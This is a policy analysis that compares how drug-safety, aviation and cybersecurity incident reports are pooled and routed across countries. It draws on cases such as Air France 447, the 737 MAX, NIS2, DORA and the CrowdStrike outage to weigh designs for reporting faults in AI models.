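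The pooled figures then rose quickly. By 16 March EMA had registered 18 cases of clots in the veins that drain the brain, among more than 20 million people vaccinated, according to *Cerebral venous sinus thrombosis after adenovirus-vectored COVID-19 vaccination*. By 21 March it had reported 62 such cases in the EU and the UK, and 24 of clots in abdominal veins, after 25 million doses, according to *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Catalonia*.

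The reported rate of brain clots rose from about 0.9 to 2.5 per million in five days. The two counts may not have used the same definition, and publicity probably prompted doctors to report older cases. At 2.5 per million, a country that had given 200,000 doses would expect half a case and have about a 61% chance of seeing none. Most small countries could not have estimated the risk from their own reports or weighed it against the vaccine's benefits, but pooling reports made both possible.

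The case also supports local judgement, because a clinician had good reason to be suspicious after seeing one or two patients with both these clots and low platelets. Ordinary clots are common, so a central analyst who counted all clots together could easily have missed a handful of unusual ones. EMA and the WHO had access to pooled reports and still gave reassurance that later looked premature.

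However, *CoViD vaccines and thrombotic events* (Merchant, 2021) reports that the UK's national regulator said on 18 March that the evidence did not suggest the vaccine caused clots. The UK had used the vaccine heavily, so the contrast was not simply between quick national regulators and a slow central one.

Similar cases then appeared after the Janssen vaccine, a development that more closely resembles a shared AI failure. Another company makes that vaccine, but it also uses a modified adenovirus, a common type of virus, to deliver its instructions to cells. Regulators and scientists came to treat the problem as a syndrome associated with adenovirus vaccines. An analyst who sorted reports only by brand would have seen two separate problems.

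Pooling reports could not make up for countries with little surveillance. *Understanding thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination*, which summarises an EMA workshop, says that the cases were detected in certain parts of the world. Participants called for better monitoring in low- and middle-income countries.

### Asking the same question at every site

Reports of suspected reactions leave out everyone who took a drug and stayed well. Health records include those people, but hospitals and insurers can rarely share the records. Distributed analysis avoids this problem by leaving the records where they are. The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel system, EMA's DARWIN EU and the Global Vaccine Data Network, which links researchers in several countries, all use versions of it.

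Each site first converts its records to a common format, so that the same program can run everywhere. One common design compares the number of cases after vaccination with the number that earlier rates would predict. Here is an invented example with three sites:

| Site | Cases expected | Cases observed | Chance of at least this many if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| B | 2 | 5 | 5% |
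| C | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| Combined | 4 | 10 | 0.8% |

None of the three sites has strong evidence alone, but their combined total would be hard to explain by chance.

Users of the program must define the illness, the period after vaccination and the comparison group, so it suits testing an existing suspicion. Members of EMA's working group on signal methods want to use DARWIN EU to gather extra evidence while regulators validate a signal that something else has already raised.

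The hospital, the bank and the benefits agency could each count how often the faulty summarising model left out an exception before and after the update, but only if they had kept the original documents, the summaries and the date of the update.

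## What aviation records and accident inquiries show

Air-accident investigators often establish who held which report on a given day, tracing warnings between airlines, manufacturers and authorities, sometimes over several years. Drug-safety databases can show patterns in pooled reports, but rarely who held each report and when. Aviation also collects many reports of near misses, which most AI reporting rules do not provide for.

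### Two routes for one fault

An airline's report of trouble with a part can be routed according to where the airline is based or who designed the part. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) uses the airline's location. Pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers have 72 hours to report an occurrence, normally to their employer. An occurrence is any event that endangers people or an aircraft, or could do so if nobody corrects it, so near misses count. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the aviation authority of the country where it is established. The authority must copy the report to the European Central Repository within 30 days of entering it in the national database, and every aviation regulator and accident investigator in the EU can read it there.

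This is close to shared-database reporting, with a relay lag of up to 30 days plus the time an authority takes to enter the report. The regulation doesn't limit that entry time, but the 30 days alone are within the 50-day limit from the earlier 12-country example. An authority that spots something of interest to another country must also forward it as soon as possible. Analysis can take longer, because an airline that identifies a risk has 30 days to send preliminary findings and, in principle, three months to send final ones.

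An airline reports to its home country, even when the event happens elsewhere. An Irish airline that has a near miss over Portugal reports to Ireland, and Portugal can find the report in the repository. Article 73 of the AI Act instead requires reports to go to the country where the harm occurred. Companies that the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies report directly to EASA, so part of the aviation system is centralised.

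The second route comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets common rules for flying between countries. Under Annex 8 of its founding treaty, a country that registers its first aircraft of a type must tell the "state of design", the country responsible for the organisation that designed the aircraft. From then on, the registering country must ensure that this organisation receives information about faults in large aircraft. The state of design decides what operators need to do and sends instructions to every country that has registered the type. Each of those countries then adopts the instructions or makes its own assessment.

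By this route, reports from a Portuguese and a Finnish airline with the same faulty part would both reach the same manufacturer, even if neither airline knew of the other. If reports were routed by foundation model in much the same way, those from the hospital, the bank and the benefits agency would all reach the model's provider and the authority responsible for it. But an airline knows which aircraft it flies, and the state of design knows which countries have registered it, whereas the hospital may not know which model it uses.

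### How the European repository performs

The repository grew from 1.1 million reports at the end of 2014 to 2.5 million at the end of 2019, submitted by 31 countries and EASA, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). The number rose faster than air traffic growth would predict, and the Commission estimated that reports were about 10% more complete than they would have been without the regulation.

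The regulation also made the data more accessible. Under the previous rules, so many details were removed from reports in the repository that EASA and national authorities could not see crucial facts. Some countries withheld reports because they feared others would use them for commercial comparisons.

The Commission found no apparent improvement in analysis and follow-up, and pointed to a shortage of resources. Authorities told it that collecting and processing reports left little time to study them. Some countries uploaded reports that mattered to another country without telling it, so it remained unaware of them. A network of analysts from the national authorities, EASA and the Commission examines the pooled data, but met only twice a year. At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to their reports after they sent them.

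The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The Commission thought the regulation had probably contributed but could not say by how much, since other safety measures were also in place. The evaluation supports central storage as a way to collect reports, but it did not test the effect on detection, because the Commission did not measure how long authorities took to recognise a fault shared by several countries.

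### The speed probes of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who did not understand what had happened, put the aircraft into a stall. The BEA, France's air-accident investigation bureau, published its final report in 2012.

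The authorities had detected an earlier version of the problem. In 2001, after several airlines reported fluctuating speed readings, France's aviation authority, the DGAC, ordered A330 operators to replace one model of probe with either of two newer ones. The aircraft that crashed in 2009 had one of those newer models, made by Thales.

Airlines reported further trouble to Airbus. BEA's final report and BEA's interim report of December 2009 show how unevenly knowledge of it spread:

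| Who, and when | Earlier events known |
|---|---|
| EASA, until 17 September 2008 | 1 |
| EASA, after a meeting with Airbus in December 2008 | 17 |
| Airbus, on the day of the crash | 20 |
| Airbus, by November 2009 | 32 |

These counts cover different periods and may use different criteria. BEA's final report records 16 cruise incidents from February 2005 to March 2009 that ten airlines had reported to Airbus. That averages fewer than two per airline over four years, although a few airlines had most of their incidents in one summer.

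Airbus rated the loss of speed readings as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, on the grounds that pilots had training and a procedure for it. It also concluded each time that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed. The reporting procedure that EASA had approved did not require Airbus to report such events, so Airbus did not pass these reports on, and EASA heard of no new cases for almost three years.

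EASA finally received the news through a national authority. Air Caraïbes, a French airline, had lost speed readings on two of its A330s and decided to replace the probes on all of them. It wrote to the DGAC, which forwarded the letter to EASA on 17 September 2008 and asked whether EASA would make the replacement mandatory. EASA asked Airbus for a review. In December Airbus presented 17 cases since 2003, nine of them from 2008, and could not explain the increase. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, EASA told the DGAC that the situation did not justify a mandatory change and that it had asked Airbus for an annual report on the trend.

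Direct reporting to EASA would have closed the three-year gap, but it probably would not have revealed the increase more than a few months sooner, since over half the cases dated from 2008. Once EASA had the pooled cases, it reached the same conclusion as Airbus. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes BEA's finding that EASA had confirmed the severity of the failure and decided not to make the change mandatory.

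That decision rested on a weak analysis. BEA found that airlines, Airbus and the authorities had focused on the probes and assumed that the procedure for pilots would contain the risk, without noticing that crews repeatedly failed to apply it. Stall warnings had sounded briefly in six of the 16 incidents, and pilots in earlier events often doubted that such warnings were real. Many incidents also lacked immediate testimony or cockpit recordings, so the crews' behaviour was hard to study. In the 13 earlier events that BEA had examined by late 2009, the aircraft always stayed within safe limits of speed and altitude, so a system that counted only actual harm would have recorded none of them.

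The probes had also passed a test that did not match real conditions. BEA's interim report noted that most of the known events occurred outside the temperatures and altitudes that the certification rules covered. EASA later updated the technical standards for probes and proposed new rules on icing.

Under-reporting hid much of the pattern. Airbus learned of 12 of the 32 events only after the crash. One foreign airline searched its recorded flight data and found 14 events, but its crews had detected and reported only four of them. If every airline's crews had reported at that rate, collecting the same number of reports would have taken 3.5 times as long as if they had reported every event. Aviation Week reported at the time that airlines had to report serious events to authorities but not to manufacturers, although EASA had guidance on which events operators should report to manufacturers.

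Air France itself saw the pattern in time to act. It had seven events between May and October 2008, all on A340s, and asked Airbus in September whether a newer Thales probe would help. Airbus replied that the newer probe was unlikely to help with ice crystals. In February 2009 Thales tested the old and new probes in severe icing, and the new one performed better. In April Air France decided to replace the probes on its whole long-range fleet. The first batch arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash. Testing the probes earlier might have helped more than sending the reports anywhere else.

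### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the aircraft seems close to a stall. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered the same software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

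The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before it crashed. That crew regained control by switching off the motor that moves the horizontal tail. Indonesia's investigators found in their 2019 report that the crew's log entry mentioned faulty speed and altitude readings, but not the continuous stall warning or the emergency checklist they had used. Neither the engineers who worked on the aircraft overnight nor the next crew knew how dangerous the flight had been. Sending the log entry to a different authority would not have helped, because it left out the details that showed the danger.

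After the first crash, the design route worked quickly. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which acts for the state of design, issued an emergency directive the next day. Nine days after the crash, countries that flew the MAX had a warning that a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly, and the procedure for stopping it. Neither document mentioned MCAS, which Boeing described to airlines a few days later.

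In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a design change the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even if 99 crews in 100 handled the fault correctly. The agency allowed flights to continue while Boeing rewrote the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

Boeing had also discovered in 2017 that an alert meant to show when two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It judged that this did not affect safety, planned to correct it in a later software update, and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash. As with Airbus and the probes, whether the regulator heard about a fault depended on how the company classified it.

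Regulators disagreed after the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, citing similarities between the two accidents. The same day, the FAA told other countries' authorities that the aircraft was still fit to fly. EASA suspended flights on 12 March, and Canada and the United States followed on 13 March. Canada and the FAA both cited satellite tracking data that showed similar flight paths, and the FAA also cited evidence from the wreckage.

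Two crashes were enough for China to ground the MAX because fatal accidents are so rare. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then. If a modern airliner has a fatal accident about once in every four million flights, the expected number of fatal accidents was 0.125, and the chance of two or more was about 0.7%. Wrong answers from a language model are far more common, so two of them would not stand out in the same way.

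Reports of the first accident had reached everyone who needed them. The main failures before the second crash were Boeing's silence about its design and the FAA's decision to let the aircraft keep flying. The case also supports keeping independent national authorities. The FAA had the closest access to the design and was among the last to act, while regulators with less technical information grounded the aircraft because the crashes looked alike. They could have been wrong, and a mistaken grounding is expensive. But a single world authority that shared the FAA's view would have kept the whole fleet flying until its view changed.

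### An engine fault found from two events

The design route can also work well with very few reports. On 17 January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust in both engines on its approach to Heathrow and landed short of the runway, but everyone survived. British investigators suspected that ice had restricted fuel flow. On 26 November that year a Delta Air Lines 777 with the same type of Rolls-Royce engine lost thrust in one engine over Montana and then recovered.

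British and American investigators compared the two flights. By March 2009 they had concluded that ice could build up in the fuel and block a part that warms the fuel with hot oil, and they called for a redesign. Regulators later made the new part mandatory. The investigators didn't have to find a statistical pattern in a large database, because both flights had detailed recordings and shared an engine type that everyone could identify, and they were used to working together.

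### Protecting people who report

An older case is the clearest aviation example of a warning that did not reach other airlines. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Its crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning on to other airlines. A good description of that one near miss would have been enough to alert TWA's pilots.

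The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the handling of reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has since received more than two million reports. NASA's analysts read each one, may call the reporter for details, and then remove identifying details before adding a selection of reports to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

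Reporters also get some legal protection. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA can remove the pilot's name and keep the aircraft type, and an AI scheme could likewise remove the hospital's name and keep the name of the model.

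ASRS reports, like drug-safety reports, cannot show how often something happens, and they can also mislead. After the Lion Air crash, journalists found reports from US pilots whose 737 MAX had pitched down soon after they engaged the autopilot. MCAS does not operate with the autopilot on, so those events probably had another cause, but a count of reports of a MAX pitching down would have included them.

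The European regulation protects reporters differently. Authorities may use reports only to improve safety, not to assign blame, and must keep personal details out of their databases. Subject to national criminal law, countries must also not prosecute accidental breaches that they learn of only through a report. The regulation bases these protections on "just culture", the principle that front-line staff should not be punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for gross negligence and deliberate violations.

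Member states have applied these protections unevenly. The Commission's evaluation found that 11 had not appointed the required body to oversee them. Only four of 31 participants in an industry workshop knew that their country had one.

Protection for individual reporters does not stop earlier incidents from counting against a company. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026 over the crash of flight AF 447. Prosecutors had argued that the companies did too little after earlier probe failures, according to Air Data News' *Airbus and Air France found guilty over 2009 AF 447 crash*. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023 because it did not think the causal link was sufficiently established.

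Such a ruling could push companies to act on warnings, or make them wary of recording warnings. The preamble to the European regulation addresses a similar problem for officials. It says that risks often become obvious only with hindsight, and that countries should not prosecute aviation authority staff for decisions that were reasonable given the information they had.

### Flight data that nobody had to report

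Recorded flight data avoid some of these problems because they cover routine flights as well as those that caused concern. The airline whose crews had reported four probe events found 14 in its recordings. Analysts can also calculate event rates because they know how many flights took place.

The FAA launched its Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007 to study safety data across airlines. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses flight recordings together with pilots' reports and other data. In the early design, much of the airlines' data stayed on servers at each company, and MITRE ran queries across them. Drug regulators use the same distributed analysis on health records. Participants agree not to use the data for penalties, and an airline can compare itself with the combined figures but not with a named rival.

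One early study found that warnings of aircraft being too close to the ground clustered around airports in northern California, where normal routes passed near mountains. The FAA changed procedures there. Each airline could have seen its own warnings, but the pooled data showed that the routes caused the problem, rather than one company's pilots.

By 2021 ASIAS drew on data from 41 airlines, which operated about 99% of US airline flights. An audit that year by the US transport department's inspector general still found that the FAA needed to improve how it predicted and prioritised risks and shared the results with its own inspectors.

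Europe's equivalent, Data4Safety, combines occurrence reports with flight recordings, air traffic data and weather data. The Commission's evaluation describes a plan to connect it to new software for the Central Repository. The software, released in October 2020, was meant to join the national databases into one view without copying them, and so improve the flow of information between countries.

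Analysts can search years of old flight recordings for faults that leave a measurable trace, such as a sudden drop in indicated airspeed. A missing exception would leave no such obvious trace in an AI system's logs.

### The patterns that leave no inquiry

Accident inquiries are a biased sample. Suppose authorities catch 95 of every 100 shared faults early and the other five cause crashes. An investigator who studies only the crashes will find that the system failed every time. The 2001 order to replace the first A330 probes appears in BEA's reports mainly because the replacements later failed too. Without the crash, few people outside aviation would have heard of the order.

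Inquiries can also miss failures of detection. A fault may appear in several countries without anyone connecting the reports, and if it never causes a crash, no investigator will look for the missed link. Air accidents also get unusually thorough investigations, while a wrongly refused benefit claim may end with a letter of apology. The cases above can therefore show how a warning stalled, but they can't be used to estimate how often routing is the cause.

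Hindsight adds a further bias. BEA could pick out the relevant reports because it knew that blocked probes had contributed to a disaster. Before June 2009, those reports were a small part of what airlines and authorities received, and BEA noted that pilots' reports were hard to sort because they were numerous and varied in seriousness.

A fairer test would identify every shared fault in a set of recorded flights, then check which faults the reporting system had caught and when. The foreign airline did part of this when it searched for probe events, but its search covered only one fault in one fleet.

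## Cybersecurity networks and official studies of central reporting

Cybersecurity resembles AI more closely than medicine or aviation does, because organisations in many countries run the same software and its supplier can change it overnight. The EU has had a network for exchanging reports of cyber incidents since 2016, and the European Commission has evaluated it. The EU's financial supervisors have compared three reporting architectures and estimated the cost of each.

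### How national teams exchange reports

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Directive of 2016, the first EU-wide cybersecurity law, set up federated reporting. It covered "operators of essential services", such as hospitals, banks and power companies, in seven sectors, as well as three kinds of digital service, including cloud computing. An operator reported a serious incident to a national authority or a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). If the incident significantly affected essential services in another member state, the authority or CSIRT had to tell that state.

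Each country also has an office called the single point of contact, which the European Commission describes as responsible for cooperation with other member states. Under the first directive, these offices sent yearly incident summaries to the Cooperation Group, where governments discuss cybersecurity policy. The technical teams exchange information through the CSIRTs Network. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports that network and runs an incident database called CIRAS.

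The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial supervisors, describe how CIRAS handles cross-border incidents in their 2025 *Report on the feasibility for further centralisation of reporting*. The reporting country marks the incident as cross-border and lists the other countries it may affect. CIRAS automatically alerts those countries and opens a discussion between them. The system also has categories for near misses and newly discovered flaws.

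This works if the first country knows whom to warn. When a failure at a Portuguese power company threatens supplies in Spain, officials in Lisbon know to call Madrid. After one bad medical summary, they would have no reason to list Ireland and Finland, because nobody has yet discovered the connection with those countries.

CSIRTs can also share "indicators of compromise", which are traces of an attack such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, without knowing who is affected. Poland's financial CSIRT distributes them to banks through MISP, an open-source sharing platform, and each bank can then search its own systems for a match. The records stay at the bank, as in distributed analysis.

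An AI equivalent might be a test document that reliably triggers the fault. The Portuguese hospital could remove the patient's details from its record, check that the model still omitted the warning, and share the document with other organisations that use the model. Those organisations could run the test in minutes. But the hospital would first have to suspect the model, and detecting a fault that appears only occasionally would take many runs.

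### What the evaluation of the first directive found

The European Commission's review of the directive found that countries rarely used the rules on notifying each other (*Impact Assessment Report*, 2020). No official count of cross-border notices appears to exist, so "rarely" is the best available estimate of how often countries shared incidents.

They had few reports to share. In the 2019 reporting round, one country had received 266 incident reports, six had received one or none, and the rest had received between 2 and 31. Even if every country in that last group had received 31, the country with 266 would have accounted for more than a quarter of the EU total. The Commission said the numbers did not reflect the true scale of incidents.

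National rules explain much of the difference. Each country decided which organisations to cover, and Finland alone named 10,897 of the 15,676 operators of essential services in the EU. Countries also set their own reporting thresholds, and national authorities told the European Commission that hardly any incidents had reached them in the previous two years. Deadlines for a first report ranged from two to 72 hours.

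In one of the most critical official findings available on federated reporting, the evaluation concluded that neither the Commission nor the two cooperation groups could systematically detect patterns in attacks across countries and sectors. It attributed this to the voluntary nature of much of the cooperation, the lack of detailed rules on sharing, and the small amount of information that reached the groups.

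Central reporting might not have worked any better, since the same thresholds would have stopped almost every report. The Commission also acknowledged that it had relied mainly on consultations because it lacked data. It could document how rarely countries exchanged reports but not measure how much sooner they would have recognised a shared attack if they had exchanged more.

The CSIRTs Network was more useful when everyone already knew about a common threat. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when attackers were targeting hospitals, it met twice a week and produced nine reports. In a survey for the evaluation, 57% of national authorities agreed "to a great extent" that the directive had improved cooperation and information exchange.

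### What NIS2 changed

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) replaced the first directive in October 2024. It covers more sectors and sets common deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. An incident can be reportable if it could cause severe disruption, even if it has not yet done so. This test is broader than the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires actual harm.

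If a significant incident concerns two or more countries, the national authority or CSIRT must inform the other affected countries and ENISA without undue delay. For other incidents, the single points of contact send ENISA anonymised, aggregated data every three months. ENISA reports its findings to the Cooperation Group and the CSIRTs Network every six months.

Urgent warnings can therefore travel quickly, but patterns made up of minor incidents may take a long time to emerge. A report that just missed one quarterly summary would wait almost three months to reach ENISA in the next one, well past the 50-day limit in the earlier 12-country example. The summaries would also make it hard to link incidents. For example, a total of 14 software failures in hospitals does not show whether the hospitals used the same software.

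Countries agreed on common templates for NIS2 reports only in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026). That January, the Commission had already proposed further amendments to streamline the rules on ransomware reporting and on supervising organisations that provide services across borders.

*Rise in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Risks Across EU Requires Strategic Oversight* (2025), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, cites a Cooperation Group figure of 1,276 reported incidents in 2024, up 18% in a year. That is an average of only about 47 per member state.

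Trends in these figures are hard to interpret. CERT.at (2026), Austria's national response team, notes that the first eight years of ENISA's published statistics contain only incidents in the sector "other", apparently from telecoms reporting, and that the sectors covered by the NIS Directive appear only from 2020. It asks ENISA to label data according to the law that required the reports. Without such labels, a new reporting duty could look like a rise in attacks.

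### Three designs for the financial sector

The fullest direct comparison of reporting architectures comes from finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU to report major IT incidents since 17 January 2025. The same law told the European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and financial markets, to study whether firms should report to a single EU hub instead. Their study compared three designs:

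- **Baseline.** Firms report to a national authority, which forwards the report to a joint system that the supervisors built on CIRAS, and separately to other bodies. The supervisors decide which other countries should hear about it.
- **Data sharing.** Firms still report to a national authority, but it enters the report into one system that passes it automatically to every authority entitled to see it.
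- **Central hub.** Firms report directly to the hub, and authorities read the reports there.

These correspond roughly to federated, shared-database and central reporting. But the baseline already includes a central database, so the study compares degrees of centralisation and does not show how much worse detection would be if countries shared no reports.

| | Baseline | Data sharing | Central hub |
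|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost at EU level | €0.4 million | €0.6 million | €9.5 million |
| Set-up cost for national authorities | €11.3 million | €8.7 million | None counted |
| Total set-up cost | €11.7 million | €9.3 million | €9.5 million |
| Yearly running cost | €2.34 million | €1.86 million | €1.90 million |
| Earliest start | January 2025 | About 3 years later | 5 or more years later |

If nobody had built anything yet, the baseline would cost the most, because each national authority would need a system for receiving and forwarding reports. The gap between the highest and lowest set-up costs is small, though, at €2.4 million, or less than €90,000 per member state.

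The estimates are also rough. The supervisors extrapolated the national costs from figures that several authorities gave them. They assumed that yearly running costs would be a fixed percentage of set-up costs, which works out at 20% for all three designs, so the yearly figures are not independent evidence that one design is cheaper to run.

#### Why the hub became less attractive

The supervisors concluded that a central hub was feasible but that its advantages had shrunk. DORA required national reporting to work by January 2025, so authorities had already paid for it or were about to. Replacing it with a hub would cost another €9.5 million and save €0.44 million a year. By the study's estimate, the savings would take more than 20 years to cover that cost, "if ever".

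Data sharing looked better in this respect because authorities could extend their existing system. It would need only minor legal changes, whereas a hub would require the EU to rewrite DORA's reporting rules. National authorities would still need their own systems to supervise firms and follow up incidents, whichever design the EU chose.

This argument depends heavily on national systems already being in place, because the supervisors found only that national reporting was expensive to replace, not that it was the best design to start with. The AI Act's national reporting route mostly does not begin until December 2027, so authorities may not yet have spent much on systems for it. If each country builds its own first, a later study of AI reporting could easily find that those systems are also too expensive to replace.

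Gartner Consulting, which the supervisors hired for an independent assessment, was more favourable to the hub. It thought the hub would probably cost the least overall in the long run and considered infrastructure costs negligible compared with the damage incidents can cause. However, it found no design that was best for everyone on every criterion.

#### Delay, data quality and sensitive information

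The study found that reporting in two steps means it takes longer for all the authorities to get the information. Direct connections between computer systems could shorten the delay. A hub would make a report available to every relevant authority at once, which the supervisors thought could speed up the response to cross-border incidents. They did not estimate how much time this would save.

Several national authorities had the opposite worry, that a hub would delay reports about the firms they supervise. They also feared losing immediate contact with those firms. A hub could avoid the delay by alerting the national authority automatically, but an automatic alert might not replace an official who knows a bank and can call its IT department.

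The study favoured the hub on data quality because one body would check every report in the same way. Under the other designs, each country checks its reports and the EU checks them again, which leaves more room for inconsistency. Shared definitions and automatic checks would reduce the problem.

Language is a problem under all three designs. A Finnish report can reach Portugal untranslated, and a hub would have to analyse reports in many languages. Better translation software has probably made this easier, but two authorities may still describe the same fault in different terms.

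Intruders could steal sensitive data under either the hub or the baseline, because the baseline also stores reports in one EU database. The hub's main additional risk is that everyone could lose access at once if it failed. The supervisors judged that if countries kept copies of the reports, the hub's security risks would be only marginally higher than the baseline's.

#### Benefits judged, not measured

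The comparison of benefits is qualitative and based on consultations, expert judgement and experience with similar systems. No one tested the three designs on the same set of incidents to see which would reveal a common cause first. The supervisors wrote the comparison before the baseline had started operating, and they listed the total number of incidents among the unknowns. They estimated, on a "best-efforts basis", that about 20% of incidents would cross borders.

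In a 2023 survey that drew 40 responses from authorities, 22 chose better and quicker identification of multiple attacks as a benefit of a hub, and 30 chose unauthorised access to or disclosure of sensitive data as a risk. Representatives of industry and other groups were keener on centralisation, with ten preferring the hub, seven data sharing and two the baseline. A hub would spare many of them from reporting the same incident several times, so their preference is not good evidence about detection.

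Better evidence may already exist. The European Central Bank (ECB) requires the large banks it supervises to report significant cyber incidents within two hours of the incident crossing a threshold. In some countries banks report directly to the ECB, while in others they report through a national authority because a national scheme came first. Researchers could compare how long reports took to arrive by each route. The study describes both routes but does not appear to compare their reporting times.

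### When several incidents count as one

DORA's detailed rules combine related incidents in two ways, one of which covers repeated incidents within a single firm. Incidents too small to report individually count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. The rule exempts the smallest firms, but others must check for such cases every month.

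Suppose a software fault costs a bank €40,000 in January, again in March and again in May. No single incident exceeds DORA's cost threshold of €100,000, but together they cost €120,000. If they also meet the other criteria, the bank has to report them.

This is a useful model for AI faults that mostly cause minor harm, because a pattern of incidents can trigger a report. But someone in the firm has to notice that the incidents share a cause, and the model works only within one firm. If the same fault cost three banks in three countries €40,000 each, none of them would have a repeated incident to report.

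The other rule lets an IT supplier file one report on behalf of several financial firms it serves. The incident must originate with a supplier, and every firm in the report must have classified it as major. The firms must all be in the same country and under the same authority, and that authority must have allowed combined reports. The largest banks and some market operators must still report individually.

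A combined report of this kind records the common cause from the start, which helps identify correlated failures, but it covers only one country. The supervisors' study describes combined reporting as "only partially developed" and argues that a central hub would deliver its full benefits only if combined reports covered several countries and sectors. It warns that authorities might find this hard to agree on.

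### One platform for product flaws

The EU has since introduced something closer to a shared database, but for a different kind of report. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect their products' security. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that this duty began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the law's full security requirements take effect.

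Manufacturers file each report once, on a Single Reporting Platform that ENISA operates. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the report goes simultaneously to ENISA and to a CSIRT in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. The early warning, due within 24 hours, must identify the member states where the product is available. According to the European Commission, the receiving CSIRT must then share the report without delay with the CSIRTs of all those states.

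This removes the weakness in the older network, because reports go to the countries where the product is available and officials no longer have to guess which ones an incident might affect. A similar rule for foundation models would send a report of a faulty update to every country where the model was in use, including those that had not noticed any harm. The design route in aviation spreads warnings in a similar way.

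A CSIRT can delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances if it has good cybersecurity reasons. The Commission set detailed conditions for these delays in December 2025. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government-held collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers and spies. Most reports of an AI model's mistakes would be less dangerous to share, but a report that explained how to bypass a model's safeguards would raise the same problem.

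The platform appeared late. *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), an entry in cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial guide to the law, noted that manufacturers could not use it on 29 June, less than three months before the duty began. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October, now explains how to register and report. The platform has operated for only three months, which is too short a time to show whether it helps authorities recognise shared flaws sooner.

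Like direct reporting to the AI Office, the platform depends on the company to recognise and report the problem. It covers security, so a summarising tool's omission of a drug warning would qualify only if an attacker had caused it.

Other sectors are still choosing their tools. ENTSO-E and DSO Entity's *Feasibility study* (2026), by two associations of European electricity network operators, considers both CIRAS and the new platform, as well as ENISA's MISP system and a purpose-built tool, for sharing information about cyberattacks. If each sector chose a different tool, reports of a flaw that affected banks, hospitals and power companies could be split across several databases.

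#### A single entry point

The financial supervisors had concluded that a hub would be more worthwhile if it covered more than finance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports that would extend beyond finance. ENISA would build it on the Cyber Resilience Act platform. The proposal is part of a broader Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that amended the AI Act in July 2026. A company would submit its information once, and the system would send it to the authorities entitled to it under NIS2, DORA, data protection law and two other EU laws. The AI Act does not appear to be one of those laws.

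The proposal mainly gives existing authorities a shared channel for receiving reports, although its name suggests central reporting. If a cloud supplier's failure hit a bank and a hospital, the bank's report would still go to a financial supervisor and the hospital's to a cybersecurity authority. The shared channel would save companies time, but it would improve detection only if somebody also had the right to search both reports and the reports named the supplier in the same way.

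### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration update to its Falcon software on Windows computers. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks in many countries lost access to their systems at the same time.

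CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then, IT staff in different countries were comparing crashes on online forums, and the company and its customers had recognised the common cause without waiting for official incident reports.

No reporting architecture discussed here would have been faster, because even a perfect central database would have received few reports before CrowdStrike withdrew the update. The first NIS Directive still applied at the time, and DORA did not yet apply. Under today's rules, NIS2 gives organisations up to 24 hours to send an early warning, and DORA gives financial firms four hours to report an incident after classifying it as major.

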